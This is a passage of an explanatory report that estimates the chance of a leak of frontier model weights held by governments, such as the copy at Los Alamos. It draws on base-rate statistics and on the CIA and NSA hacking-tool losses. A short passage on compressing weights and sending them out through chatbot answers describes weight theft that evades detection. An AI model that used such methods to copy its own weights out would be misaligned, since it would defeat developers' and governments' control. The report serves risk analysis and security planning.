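# Estimating the chance that a government-held copy of frontier model weights would leak

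## Government copies of model weights, and how a record of leaks becomes a rate

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A chatbot such as ChatGPT consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of these numbers, and the file holds almost everything the developer paid for in training. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Until recently, the companies that train the most capable (frontier) models kept the weights on their own machines or a cloud partner's. Customers, including governments, sent questions over a network and received answers. That began to change in 2025, when a frontier developer's weights went onto a supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

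The record of government-held model weights covers less than two years, and there is no confirmed theft of frontier weights anywhere, so that record is not enough to estimate the chance of a leak. An estimate has to use the record of older secrets that governments have kept and lost, such as hacking tools, intelligence documents and the contents of classified networks. This first requires knowing what a thief would be after, who holds it, and how to turn a handful of past losses into a probability.

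A government-held copy here means a full set of weights on machines that a government or its contractor runs. A leak is any event in which a usable copy reaches someone not authorised to have it, even if nobody publishes the copy or notices the leak.

### What a thief would take

Developers usually store each parameter, or learned number, in one or two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters fills one to two terabytes. OpenAI has not published the size of the model at Los Alamos, so a trillion is only a round figure for a large model. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized portable drive. Sending them takes about 44 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and about four and a half hours over one ten times faster.

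Compression can also make the file smaller. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model sixteenfold with a 1.6% loss of accuracy on a standard knowledge test. Their measurements on larger models suggest that ratios of 100 or more may be possible with them. Sixteenfold compression would reduce a two-terabyte file to 125 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory card.

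A thief needs only one copy of the weights. The original stays in place, so nothing goes missing, and every further copy is as good as the first. The owner cannot disable a stolen copy the way they could change a stolen password, so it keeps working as long as someone has hardware to run it. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

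While the weights stay with the developer, a government can cut off public access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That worked because the public had only ever reached the models through Anthropic's service. Such an order cannot disable a copy of the weights on a foreign disk.

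The only real obstacle to running a leaked copy is hardware. A running model must fit in the memory of specialised chips, and one to two terabytes would fill roughly ten to twenty current data-centre chips. That is a serious obstacle for a disgruntled technician acting alone but a minor one for an intelligence service.

### The copy at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under an agreement with the US national laboratories (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). The o-series models are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that Venado would move to a secure, classified network and serve researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore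 and Sandia, the three laboratories that look after the American nuclear arsenal.

The model was running by 28 August. In a second announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified it as o3 and said Venado had moved to the classified network "earlier this year". The definition of a government-held copy has to include contractors because the best-documented copy is on a machine run by a private company, Triad National Security, which manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy.

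Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights, for installation on Venado. Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, says Venado moved to the secure network in August, while the laboratory says only "earlier this year". If Keating is right, the weights spent about three months on a machine that was not yet on the classified network and that scientists were using for a wide range of ordinary research.

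Carrying the weights in briefcases removed the risk that someone would intercept the file in transmission, but it also meant that for a while the weights were on portable drives as well as on the supercomputer. A full estimate of exposure has to include those drives until somebody wipes or destroys them. The same applies to backups, and to Venado's own storage when the laboratory retires it. Keating says supercomputers at Los Alamos now last three to five years.

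The commonly cited figure of 15,000 scientists is an upper limit on how many people may use the model, and probably a high one. OpenAI wrote that the national laboratories together "host approximately 15,000 scientists". Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI's models for national security research* turned this into "up to 15,000 scientists" who would have access to Venado and its models. But Venado serves three of the seventeen laboratories, and since it moved to a classified network, users presumably also need clearance for that network.

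Even an exact count of users would be the wrong number for estimating the chance of weight theft, because using the model doesn't give someone a copy of the weights. When a scientist at Los Alamos types a question on a desktop computer, software on Venado runs the model and sends back only text. A user could save thousands of answers and train an imitation on them, but Brown and colleagues note that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original, and an imitation is a different loss from a leak of the weights.

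The people who can reach the file itself are those who administer Venado's storage, maintain the software that loads the model, handle the backups or service the disks. OpenAI's agreement also provides for advice from company researchers with security clearances, though they could advise on safety without access to the file. The laboratory has not announced how many people can reach the file. A few dozen is a reasonable guess for a machine of this size, but only a guess. A user of the model could also gain access to the file by exploiting a flaw in the system, and classified systems did turn out to have such flaws in 2026, but that should be counted with the other break-ins.

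### Who holds weights and who only has access

An agency holds a copy of the weights, rather than just using the model, if its own staff or its contractor's staff could copy the file. By that test, much government AI use creates no new copy. In May 2024, for example, Sandia gave its staff a chatbot for sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia Lab News described it as the laboratory's own instance of ChatGPT in its own "box" within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The box separates Sandia's questions from those of other customers, but it doesn't give Sandia access to the weights, because Microsoft runs the machines and sells use of the model, not the file. Sandia is also a co-user of a government-held copy through Venado.

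It is harder to tell whether other agencies hold a copy of the weights. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic surveillance, has been using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which relays an Axios story with two sources. According to a later report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were inside the agency. These reports are equally consistent with the weights never having left Anthropic's data centres and with a copy being on an NSA machine.

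The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department for AI services on classified systems, which the Center for American Progress mentions. A classified service may run on government hardware or in a secure facility that a cloud company operates. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Testers can do much of their work through a hosted interface, so an agreement to test is weak evidence that the government holds a copy.

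Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, could lead to many more government-held copies or to none. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA designates after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers would give the federal government "access" to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, under conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk. The order does not use the word "weights", so a developer could satisfy it by providing a login instead of a copy.

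Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so what outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended the White House briefings. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that during the 30-day review the models would sit in "high-security environments" with detailed logs of who accessed them, and that the rules would limit employees' access. It is unclear whether these environments and employees would be the government's or the developer's. If they are the government's, the government would hold at least one copy of every covered model for a month. If they are the developer's, the framework adds monitoring but no copies. In September, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the missing incident-reporting rules that it was still an open question who has access to the models or reviews them. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's (2026)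 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* listed as unknown whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

That leaves the copy at Los Alamos as the only one an estimate can treat as established. There may well be others, in the United States and elsewhere, since an agency with a classified copy has little reason to announce it. Many agencies may also run open-weight models, but a thief would gain nothing by stealing those copies because anyone can download the weights.

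### An insider, a foreign service, or everyone

"The weights leaked" can describe three quite different situations, and an estimate that does not distinguish them will mislead.

In the mildest case, an insider has a copy. Suppose an administrator copies the weights to a drive and takes it home. This already counts as a leak, because the laboratory authorised her only to handle the weights at work. It may not have done any harm yet. She probably has no hardware that could run the model, and investigators may recover the drive before she gives or sells it to anyone.

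A foreign intelligence service that has the copy can get the hardware to run the model and has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. It may have got the file from an insider or by breaking into the network. The owner may learn of the loss years later or never. Only one more party has the model, but that party can put substantial resources into using it.

A leak can also make the weights available to everyone. Somebody posts the file, other people copy it within hours, and no court order or arrest can recover all the copies. The owner and the public learn of the leak almost immediately.

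One situation can turn into another. An insider may sell to a foreign service, and a foreign service may publish what it stole in order to embarrass the owner. For this reason it is easiest to estimate the chance of any leak first and then ask what share of leaks ends in each way. If the chance of a leak over some period were 15%, and one leak in three ended in publication, the chance of publication would be 5%. (Both figures are invented.)

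The three also differ in how likely they are to enter the historical record. Publications almost always do, while thefts by foreign services come to light when a defector talks or an investigator gets lucky. A rate computed from publicly known losses will therefore be roughly right for publication but too low for theft by a foreign service, and we can't tell from the record how much too low.

### From a record to a rate

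A base rate is the number of past events divided by the exposure, or the amount of opportunity for such events. One natural unit of exposure is the store-year, which is one collection of secret material kept for one year. Two agencies that each kept a store for five years contribute ten store-years. A model the government held for 30 days under the August framework would contribute about 0.08 store-years, and a dozen such models would contribute roughly one.

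A rate is not yet a probability. A rate of 0.5 a year does not mean a 50% chance of a leak within a year, and a rate of 2 a year plainly cannot mean 200%. To get from one to the other, cut the period of t years into a great many short slices. In each of n slices the chance of an event is rate × t/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − rate × t/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter this approaches exp(−rate × t), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one event is the remainder:

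chance over t years = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

For small rates the result is close to rate × t. For larger ones it bends away and never reaches 100%.

The harder problem is that the record usually holds one event, or two, or none. Write k for the number of events and T for the exposure. The obvious estimate, k/T, behaves badly when k is small. With no events it gives a rate of exactly zero, which would mean that ten quiet years prove a store can never leak. A standard repair goes back to Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician:

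estimated rate = (k + 0.5)/T

The extra half comes from the choice of prior. In Bayesian statistics, the prior gives a weight to each possible rate, and those weights are then adjusted by how well each rate fits the data. Jeffreys worked out a prior that leads to the same conclusions whether one uses events per year or, for example, the average number of years between events. For events of this sort, it gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√rate. After k events in exposure T, the adjusted weights form a gamma distribution with mean (k + 0.5)/T. The half raises the estimate by 50% when there has been one event, but by only 2.5% when there have been twenty.

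If an agency kept a store of secret material for ten years and lost it once, the Jeffreys estimate is 1.5/10, or 0.15 losses a year. The formula then gives the chance of at least one more loss as 1 − exp(−0.15), about 14%, over one further year and 1 − exp(−0.45), about 36%, over three.

The 36% treats 0.15 as if it were known, and one event cannot pin a rate down that well. The middle 95% of the gamma distribution in this example runs from about 0.01 to 0.47 a year, which for a single year means a chance anywhere between 1% and 37%. To carry that uncertainty through, one averages the chance of no event, exp(−rate × t), over the whole distribution. The average has a simple form, and subtracting it from one gives

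chance over t years = 1 − (T/(T + t))^(k + 0.5)

With T = 10, t = 3 and k = 1 this is 1 − (10/13)^1.5, or about 33%.

Admitting more uncertainty about the leak rate, while keeping its average the same, lowers the estimated chance of a leak, because each equal increase in the rate adds less to that chance than the one before. Suppose the annual rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, so that it averages 0.15. Over three years, the low rate gives a 14% chance of a leak and the high rate 53%. These average 33%, below the 36% that a rate of 0.15 gives. Over one year the difference is trivial (13% against 14%), but it grows with the length of the forecast.

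Here is how the figures move with the number of events, for ten store-years of exposure:

| Events in ten store-years | Estimated rate per year | Chance in one year, rate treated as known | Chance in three years, rate treated as known | Chance in three years, uncertainty carried through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 14% | 36% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 22% | 53% | 48% |
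| 5 | 0.55 | 42% | 81% | 76% |

Adding or removing one event changes the estimate far more than choosing between the last two columns does. Whether a past incident counts as a theft therefore deserves more attention than the statistics.

When the record contains no events, it is often more honest to give an upper bound on the rate than an estimate. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no events in exposure T would be exp(−r × T). That chance falls to 5% when r × T is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. Ten clean store-years therefore rule out only rates above 0.3 a year at that confidence level, and a rate of 0.3 means a 26% chance of loss in the next year. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take 300 clean store-years.

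Venado, at Los Alamos, shows that a short record without leaks is weak evidence about the leak rate. If nobody has taken the weights since May 2025, the record is about 1.6 store-years without a leak. That gives an upper bound of almost two leaks a year, which doesn't rule out any rate that anyone thought plausible. The Jeffreys estimate is about 0.3 a year, but it comes almost entirely from the prior rather than from the record at Los Alamos. A useful estimate therefore needs a reference class, a set of past situations similar enough that their record can inform this one.

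The unit of exposure has to match the way the loss happens. If an agency with 5,000 cleared people lost one store to an insider in ten years, that would be one event in 50,000 person-years, and the Jeffreys estimate would be 3 per 100,000 person-years. For 15,000 users of Venado, that rate gives 0.45 expected leaks a year, or a 36% chance of a leak in any one year. For 30 administrators, the chance is about 0.1%. Neither result is reliable without knowing how many of the 5,000 people could have reached the store. If only 50 could, the exposure was 500 person-years, the rate is a hundred times higher, and the chance of a leak through the 30 administrators is nearly 9% a year.

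### What the formulas assume

All of this arithmetic rests on a constant rate, independent events and complete records, and secret stores violate each of them to some degree.

A constant rate means that a store is as likely to leak in its first year as in its last, and that the coming years will resemble past ones. Brown and colleagues make the same assumption on a smaller scale. In their model, an attacker smuggles weights out through a public chatbot's answers and faces a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft that takes D days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^D. At a 1% daily chance of detection, a 100-day theft succeeds 37% of the time. Compressing the weights sixteenfold cuts the theft to about six days and raises its chance of success to 94%. Venado has no public chatbot, so those odds do not carry over, but the example shows that a change in technique can more than double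 a risk while the defences stay the same. A rate from 2015 may be too low for 2026 if attackers have better tools now, or too high if agencies learned from their losses. A model also loses value as newer ones overtake it, so the relevant holding period is the time during which the copy is still worth stealing.

Independence means that one leak makes another neither more nor less likely. Assuming independence causes little error for a single store. It causes more with several copies, because laboratories that use the same hardware and software share the same flaws, so leaks come in clusters. The chance that at least one copy leaks is then somewhat lower than the formula gives, and the chance that several leak together is much higher.

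Incomplete records are the most serious problem, and they can bias the rate in either direction. Undiscovered thefts make k too small. But outsiders often learn that a secret store existed only because it leaked, so stores that stayed safe are left out of the count, which makes T too small. In the earlier example, one theft in ten store-years gave a rate of 0.15. If the agency missed two further thefts, the rate should be 0.35. If instead nine other agencies each kept a similar store for ten years and lost nothing, it should be 0.015.

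## The theft of the CIA's hacking tools in 2016

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, began posting internal files about the hacking tools of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in a series it called Vault 7. A CIA programmer had copied the files more than ten months earlier. The case is a natural first comparison for a copy of model weights, because the CIA kept valuable digital files on a closed network and someone who helped run that network got a copy out.

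Much of what outsiders know comes from the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal inquiry that Senator Ron Wyden released in redacted form in June 2020. The rest comes mainly from the trials of the programmer, Joshua Schulte.

### What the CIA kept and who could reach it

The tools belonged to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which breaks into foreign computers and phones for the CIA. Its programmers worked on a network called DevLAN. They kept their code in a repository called Stash and described their projects on an internal wiki, Confluence. Finished tools went into a protected folder, which the inquiry calls Gold. The network also regularly backed up Stash and Confluence to a separate folder.

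DevLAN had no connection to the internet. Patrick Leedom, a forensic analyst who worked with the FBI on the case, testified at the 2022 retrial that a list of accounts from April 2016 showed about 180 users (*United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022). He said most of them could not open the backups because that required administrator access to one of the servers.

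The defence's expert, Steve Bellovin, disputed this in a statement that emptywheel (2020) published. He argued that a user name and password for the wiki's server were enough to take the backups, and that the password was on a page open to a whole branch of the Center. If he is right, anyone in that branch could have taken them, not just the handful of people who had access by Leedom's account.

### How the theft happened and how the CIA found out

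Schulte worked at the Center from 2012 to 2016 and was for a time one of its server administrators. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* gives the official account. After he had a dispute with a colleague, managers moved him to another branch in March 2016. In April he used his administrator powers to regain control of a project. Managers noticed, warned him, and ordered the transfer of administrator rights from the programmers to another division. But an administrator session that Schulte had already opened on a server stayed open. On 20 April, after his colleagues had left the office, he used it to copy the backups and then deleted hundreds of log files. By 5 May he had sent the material to WikiLeaks from home and wiped his computer's drives.

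Nobody at the CIA noticed the theft for 321 days, although it had left a trace in the access times of the backup files. Leedom found that one set of wiki backups, made on 3 March 2016, had been accessed on 20 April, while nobody had touched the others since the system made them. He could tell this set mattered because its contents matched what WikiLeaks had posted. If the thief had published nothing, investigators would have had no text to compare and no particular reason to look at access times.

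The CIA task force came to a similar view. It wrote that if someone had stolen the data for a foreign state and never published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that this was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the computers that individual units run for their own work outside the main office network. The theft is on record because the data went to a publisher.

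In March 2020 a jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and of lying to the FBI but could not agree on the theft charges. He represented himself at the retrial. Courthouse News reported that he told the jury the network was too poorly monitored for the government to prove which of the many people with access had taken the files, and that prosecutors had no theory of what device had carried them out. The jury convicted him in July 2022 on eight counts, including the theft and the transmission to WikiLeaks.

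On 1 February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years, which also covers a separate conviction for child sexual abuse images. RCFP's *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case* describes it as the longest sentence so far for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying for a state. The Department of Justice puts the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars. Furman, however, said that "we will likely never know the full extent of the damage," according to Fortune (2024).

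### How much he took

The task force estimated that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide, again, because DevLAN did not record what its users did. Evidence at the first trial pointed to an amount closer to one terabyte, according to an emptywheel passage that a reader posted under Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020).

For a trillion-parameter model, the middle figure is about the size of one copy of the weights, and the highest would be at least seventeen copies. The lowest, 180 gigabytes, would be enough for one copy after sixteenfold compression. Whatever the true volume was, one person took it from a network with no internet connection, and the agency did not notice.

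However, the volume of data taken is a poor guide to harm. The whole first publication came from a single wiki backup, which had a database of only about 390 megabytes and an archive of attachments. A few hundred megabytes of a wiki can expose years of work, but a similarly small part of a weight file is close to worthless because a model needs practically all of its parameters to run.

The CIA apparently did not lose its finished tools, which were in the Gold folder. The CIA task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have that folder. Gold was better protected than the rest and, at several terabytes, harder to get out. WikiLeaks had also been publishing older code from Stash, although Gold held newer versions that were easier to use. Prosecutors later said that Schulte had stolen the "entire" archives of tool development, but that is compatible with the task force's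 view if the archives were the backups and Gold was separate.

Gold is also the closer analogue of a weight file, since it was a finished product, stored in bulk, behind tighter permissions than the working material around it. The case is therefore partly reassuring, because a determined insider did not get the most valuable folder even though it was on the same carelessly run network. Permissions don't deserve all the credit, though, since size was one of the task force's three reasons, and compression can remove much of that obstacle for someone stealing weights.

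### Which of the failings would matter for weights

DevLAN had passed certification and met every agency requirement at the time, but the task force called day-to-day security at the Center "woefully lax" and listed the problems. Official approval of a classified network is therefore weak evidence that its contents are safe, whether at Los Alamos or at the CIA.

Three of the failings would directly affect the security of a weight file. DevLAN had no monitoring of user activity and no robust server logs, so a large copy triggered no alert. Users shared administrator passwords, which let more people reach sensitive files and made it harder to tell afterwards who had done so. The Center also had no effective controls on removable drives, which are the obvious way to take files off a network without an internet connection.

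Other failings apply less directly to model weights. The Center did not divide most of its sensitive tools into compartments, so someone working on one project could often reach others. Compartments limit a thief to part of a collection, but the software that runs a model has to load all of its weights, and the people who maintain that software need access to all of them too. Keeping that group small helps protect the weights. The Center also left old data available to users indefinitely. For weights, the danger is a forgotten backup of the current model, and the files Schulte took were backups.

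The Center had also not planned how to limit the damage if its tools leaked. Such plans can work for hacking tools, because a software company that learns of a flaw can fix it, and the stolen tool then stops working on updated machines. No similar fix can disable a stolen model, so protection depends more on preventing the theft.

The remaining failings concerned people. No single officer was responsible for the security of all the agency's systems. Reviews of staff with special privileges covered the main office network but not mission systems such as DevLAN. Different offices held separate warning signs about employees and did not combine them. In Schulte's case, managers saw a warning sign and acted within days, but one open session meant they were still too late.

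The CIA has very probably fixed some of these problems in the decade since the theft. The task force recommended stricter handling of hacking tools, with the tools, the knowledge of them and the people who use them kept apart and access limited to those who need it. It also wrote that mission systems did not require activity monitoring "at that time", which suggests that the rule had changed by October 2017. But most of the public information is about recommendations. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* describes the letter that Wyden sent to the Director of National Intelligence in June 2020. He asked whether the intelligence agencies' top-secret network yet required more than a password to log in, and whether the director would adopt nearly two dozen recommendations from the agencies' inspector general. He also called it a mistake to have exempted those agencies from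 the baseline security rules for the rest of the government. Wyden sits on the intelligence committee and was still seeking unclassified answers to such basic questions three years after the leak, so outsiders have little basis for judging how far the risk has fallen.

### How many years and how many people

Estimating a rate from the theft requires a figure for how long the store had existed, and there is no firm public start date. Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020) reports that, after the leak, researchers at the security company Symantec connected the CIA to a hacking group they had tracked since 2011. The agency must have had tools by then and kept them somewhere, though perhaps not on DevLAN. Counting from 2011 to the theft gives one loss in about five store-years, for a Jeffreys estimate of 1.5/5, or 0.3 losses a year. If the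 store dates from 2006, the estimate halves to 0.15.

The count of store-years can also continue after the theft. The CIA went on hacking and presumably still has a store of tools. In September 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described cyber teams as central to its missions (Otto, 2026, *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*). Treating the agency as one continuous store from 2011 to the end of 2026 gives 16 store-years, and no second theft from it has become public.

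Other American agencies also have such tools, so a wider count has to include both their losses and the years they held such tools. The NSA lost hacking tools between 2013 and 2017, and the table counts those losses as two for illustration. The number of government stores is also an assumption, since agencies do not publish lists of them. Both columns of chances reflect the uncertainty about the rate.

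| What counts as the exposure | Store-years | Losses | Estimated rate per year | Chance in one year | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA store, 2011 to the theft | 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 24% | 51% |
| CIA store, if it dates from 2006 | 10 | 1 | 0.15 | 13% | 33% |
| CIA stores, 2011 to 2026 | 16 | 1 | 0.09 | 9% | 23% |
| Five US government stores, 2011 to 2026 | 80 | 3 | 0.04 | 4% | 12% |
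| Ten US government stores, 2011 to 2026 | 160 | 3 | 0.02 | 2% | 6% |
| Gold folder only, 2011 to the theft | 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 9% | 21% |

Estimates of the three-year chance range from 51% down to 6%, even though what Schulte did is not in dispute. The last row shows that the estimate also depends on what counts as a loss. If only the finished tools count, the same five years contain no loss and the estimate falls by two-thirds, although most of the remaining estimate comes from the prior.

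The choice is even harder when counting people instead of stores. About 180 users over five years make 900 person-years, if the headcount stayed level, and one theft gives a rate of 1.7 per 1,000 person-years. If only ten administrators could reach the backups (an invented figure), the exposure was 50 person-years and the rate was eighteen times as high. The two rates give a 5% and a 59% chance of a leak in a year when applied to a guessed 30 administrators at Los Alamos. Better headcounts would help, but they are secret. The classified details that Schulte emailed to a reporter from jail included the number of employees in particular CIA cyber groups.

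### Why a store that failed gives too high a rate

Selection bias is a more serious problem for the 0.3 in the first row than the uncertain start date. An estimate that starts from Vault 7 uses a store chosen because it leaked, so the numerator is guaranteed to include at least one loss.

Suppose twenty agencies each keep a store for five years, and each store has a true rate of 0.02 losses a year. The expected number of losses over the 100 store-years is two. An analyst who can see all twenty stores and counts two losses estimates a rate of 2.5/100, or 0.025, which is close to the true rate. An analyst who hears only about one of the stores that leaked estimates 1.5/5, or 0.3, which is fifteen times too high. If the true rate were 0.001, there would probably be no leak, but if one did happen, the second analyst would still estimate 0.3.

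If a store was chosen because it leaked, the fact that it leaked is no evidence about the leak rate. Any store chosen this way will have leaked, whether leaks are common or very rare. How long it took to leak is slight evidence, since stores with high leak rates tend to leak early, but little can be inferred from the timing of one store whose start date is uncertain.

Ending the count at the theft makes the bias worse, because it leaves out all the later years without a known theft. Extending the count to 2026 fixes that problem, but the estimate is still biased because the CIA was included only because of Vault 7. The rows that cover more stores are closer to a fair sample, but they require guessing how many stores stayed safe.

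A rate between 0.02 and 0.09 a year is easier to defend than 0.3 for leaks that end in publication. That range may be too low for thefts by a foreign service, because some of the years with no known leak may have included thefts that were never made public.

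## Hacking tools lost by the NSA, 2013 to 2017

The NSA lost hacking tools more than once in the years around the CIA theft, which should make its record more useful than a single loss for estimating a rate, but nobody outside the government knows how many separate losses there were. An anonymous group published some of the tools, and two men who worked for the agency had taken secret material home. These could be three independent losses, or the group could have got its files from one of the two homes.

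Much of the material came from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that broke into foreign networks. Security companies call the hackers behind the unit's software the Equation Group.

### What the Shadow Brokers published

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers appeared online on 12 August 2016 and offered to auction a collection of NSA tools. According to *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (Schneier, 2017), it published four sets of files over the next eight months. Three contained tools for breaking into routers, mail servers and Windows computers. The other was the working folder of an NSA analyst who was breaking into SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments.

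In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue, one of the Windows tools, to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and from NotPetya, another attack that used the leaked tools, at billions of dollars each. These figures measure the severity of a leak and don't help estimate its likelihood.

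The usual estimate is that the theft happened in 2012 or 2013. Schneier (2017) explains in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* that this estimate is based on time stamps in the files and the tools' limited support for Windows 8. But this evidence only gives an earliest date, because someone who copied a 2013 folder in 2015 would have the same files.

The tools stayed useful for years. Of the eight Windows flaws they exploited, Microsoft had fixed three by the presumed date of the theft and fixed another in 2014. It fixed the other four only in 2017, after the NSA warned it, so a thief who took the tools in 2013 could have exploited those four for about four years.

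Four people with direct knowledge of the inquiry told Reuters that investigators were initially focusing on the theory that an operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them (*Probe of leaked US NSA hacking tools examines operative's 'mistake'*, Deccan Chronicle). Schneier also thought the router and mail-server tools came from a staging server, an outside machine where NSA hackers keep tools during an operation. But he thought the SWIFT files came from a computer inside the agency, and that the four sets almost certainly had more than one source.

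*Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up* (Abdollah and Tucker, 2019) reported that, almost three years after the first release, the authorities had never publicly linked anyone to the Shadow Brokers. It quoted Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, as saying that "anything could be true".

### What Martin and Pho took home

Harold Martin worked at government agencies from 1993 to 2016 as a contractor for at least seven companies. In his plea agreement, *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019), he admitted stealing classified papers and files from his workplaces between the late 1990s and August 2016. The material came from the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command and the office that runs American spy satellites.

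FBI agents searched Martin's home in Maryland on 27 August 2016. Abdollah and Tucker report that investigators found 50 terabytes of information in his house, his car and an unlocked shed. That is 25 times the size of a two-terabyte weight file, though the figure doesn't separate classified files from the rest. One of the Cyber Command documents is dated 17 August 2016, so Martin was still able to take secrets home five days after the Shadow Brokers appeared and publicly offered American hacking tools for sale.

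It is less clear whether he had the tools themselves. The plea agreement lists twenty documents, including a user's guide for an NSA intelligence-gathering tool, but no tool. Reuters' *NSA Contractor Indicted Over Massive Theft of Classified Data* (2017) cites unnamed officials who said he took more than 75% of TAO's hacking tools. Prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to anyone, and his lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder. He received nine years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, prosecutors told the court that thefts like his often force the government to treat the material as compromised and to change or abandon programmes.

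Nghia Pho worked directly on the tools as a TAO developer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Nghia Hoang Pho* (2017), he admitted taking classified material home, on paper and in digital form, from 2010 to March 2015. In a letter to the judge (NSA, 2018), NSA director Michael Rogers described a "tremendous volume" of collection tools that Pho had left unprotected, some of them on devices connected to the internet. Rogers wrote that the agency had to abandon important initiatives as a result. Pho was sentenced to 66 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*.

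The Week's *NSA employee pleads guilty to stealing classified documents* relays a New York Times report that hackers working for Russia were believed to have stolen the documents from Pho's home computer. The court papers do not establish that anyone copied the tools from him.

The most detailed technical account is Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus firm with a stake in the matter, was responding to press claims that Russian hackers had used its software to find secret files on an NSA worker's computer. The report describes a home computer in the Baltimore area on which the firm's antivirus program detected Equation Group tools between September and November 2014. The program automatically sent the company an archive that held tools, what looked like their source code and four documents with classification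 markings. Kaspersky says that its chief executive had the archive deleted and that it found no sign of the files leaving the company.

On 4 October 2014, the user of the same computer also installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing a backdoor that could give outsiders hidden access. Kaspersky does not name the user, but the computer was probably Pho's, since he lived near Baltimore and was taking work home at the time. However, the press reports that Kaspersky was answering described a contractor and dated the incident to 2015.

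If it was his computer, the tools reached Kaspersky, and whoever controlled the backdoor could also have taken them. This still counts as one loss in a base rate, because one person took the material out of the NSA. Counting each recipient would measure how badly he protected the files at home, not how often secrets leave the agency.

### Chinese groups had some of the tools first

Two studies found that hacking groups linked to China had used NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. The first, Symantec's *Buckeye* (May 2019), concerns a group of the same name, which other companies call APT3. On 31 March 2016, the group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers did not publish DoublePulsar until April 2017.

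Unlike the published version, Buckeye's variant had code for newer versions of Windows and an extra layer of disguise. The group never used FuzzBunch, the NSA's program for managing such tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them. Symantec thought the technical evidence best supported the explanation that Buckeye recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tool from that. It thought theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider fitted the evidence less well.

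*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), the other study, presents stronger evidence of copying. It examines Jian, a tool that gives an intruder already on a Windows computer full control of it. Itkin and Cohen, from the security company Check Point, attribute Jian to a Chinese group called APT31. Its core carries a date of 27 October 2014, and it closely matches EpMe, an NSA tool from 2013 or earlier.

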